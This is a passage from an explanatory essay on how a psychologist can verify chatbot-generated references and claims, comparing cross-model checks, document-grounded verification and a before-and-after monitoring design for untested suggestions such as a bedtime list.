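The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this reasoning, at least for references. The three chatbots that got the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong disagreed with one another. In Naser's test, references that a model repeated were more likely to be real, but the psychologist still has to look up even a repeated reference.

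The evidence about claims is thinner. When Kalai and colleagues withheld answers that changed between two attempts, the models made fewer errors, but a model can also give the same wrong answer twice. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* that methods based on repeated answers inherit the biases of the model they check, but they take this from earlier work and don't test it. None of these studies measured how often two current models agree on a false claim about psychotherapy.

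Sigloch and Benzmüller's system compares a model's text with the original documents. In reports on damaged medical devices, it detected over 83% of invented details such as dates and serial numbers but, even with the right documents available, only 72% of invented statements in free text. It passes unresolved cases to a person.

A second model is more useful for finding sources than for confirming the answer. The psychologist could ask it, "Which trial compared online and face-to-face CBT in adolescents, and how old were the participants?" She can then look up any trial it names. If it names none, she has learned little, because such a trial may still exist.

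### Leave it out, or try it and monitor

Some clinicians might exclude every claim they can't verify. This simple rule keeps them from accepting a claim because it sounds plausible, which a fluent model can easily achieve even when the claim is false. The rule suits statements that a reader will take as fact. A court may exclude an expert's whole testimony over a false reference, so a psychologist shouldn't present a claim as established in her report if she couldn't verify it.

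Strict exclusion goes too far as a rule for treatment, because therapists do many sensible things that nobody has tested. If the psychologist applied the rule consistently, she would also have to reject an experienced colleague's untested suggestions and many of her own. This caution may harm the patient if it leads her to do nothing.

The opposite position is to accept clinically plausible suggestions and monitor the patient. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, supports part of this. It holds clinicians accountable for their decisions, advises them to document how AI output influenced those decisions, and calls for human review and a crisis plan. But it doesn't recommend acting on unverified claims, and it warns against accepting a tool's recommendations uncritically.

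Plausibility is weak evidence that a claim is true, because a model's false claims usually sound plausible too. Monitoring a patient's progress can also mislead, because people often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever the therapist does. If a patient sleeps better a week after starting a bedtime list, the list may not have caused the improvement.

The psychologist can reduce this problem by measuring before she starts. Lavell and colleagues randomly assigned patients to wait one, two or three weeks before treatment, and tracked their symptoms throughout. Symptoms stayed stable during the wait and tended to improve after treatment. Because the patients started treatment at different times, coincidence is a less likely explanation for the improvement. With a single patient, the psychologist could decide beforehand how large an improvement would count, then record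 sleep for two weeks before suggesting the list and two weeks after. The patient could then stop using the list for two weeks to see whether the sleep problem returns.

Monitoring works only for harm that shows up early and that the psychologist can undo. It would not justify stopping diazepam in a week, since the first sign of trouble could be a seizure. For suggestions like the bedtime list, trying and monitoring is the better policy, provided the patient knows the idea is untested and agrees to it. In the notes, the psychologist can write that she suggested the list, that she found no study of it, and that the patient fell asleep sooner in the second fortnight, but she shouldn't write that the list works.
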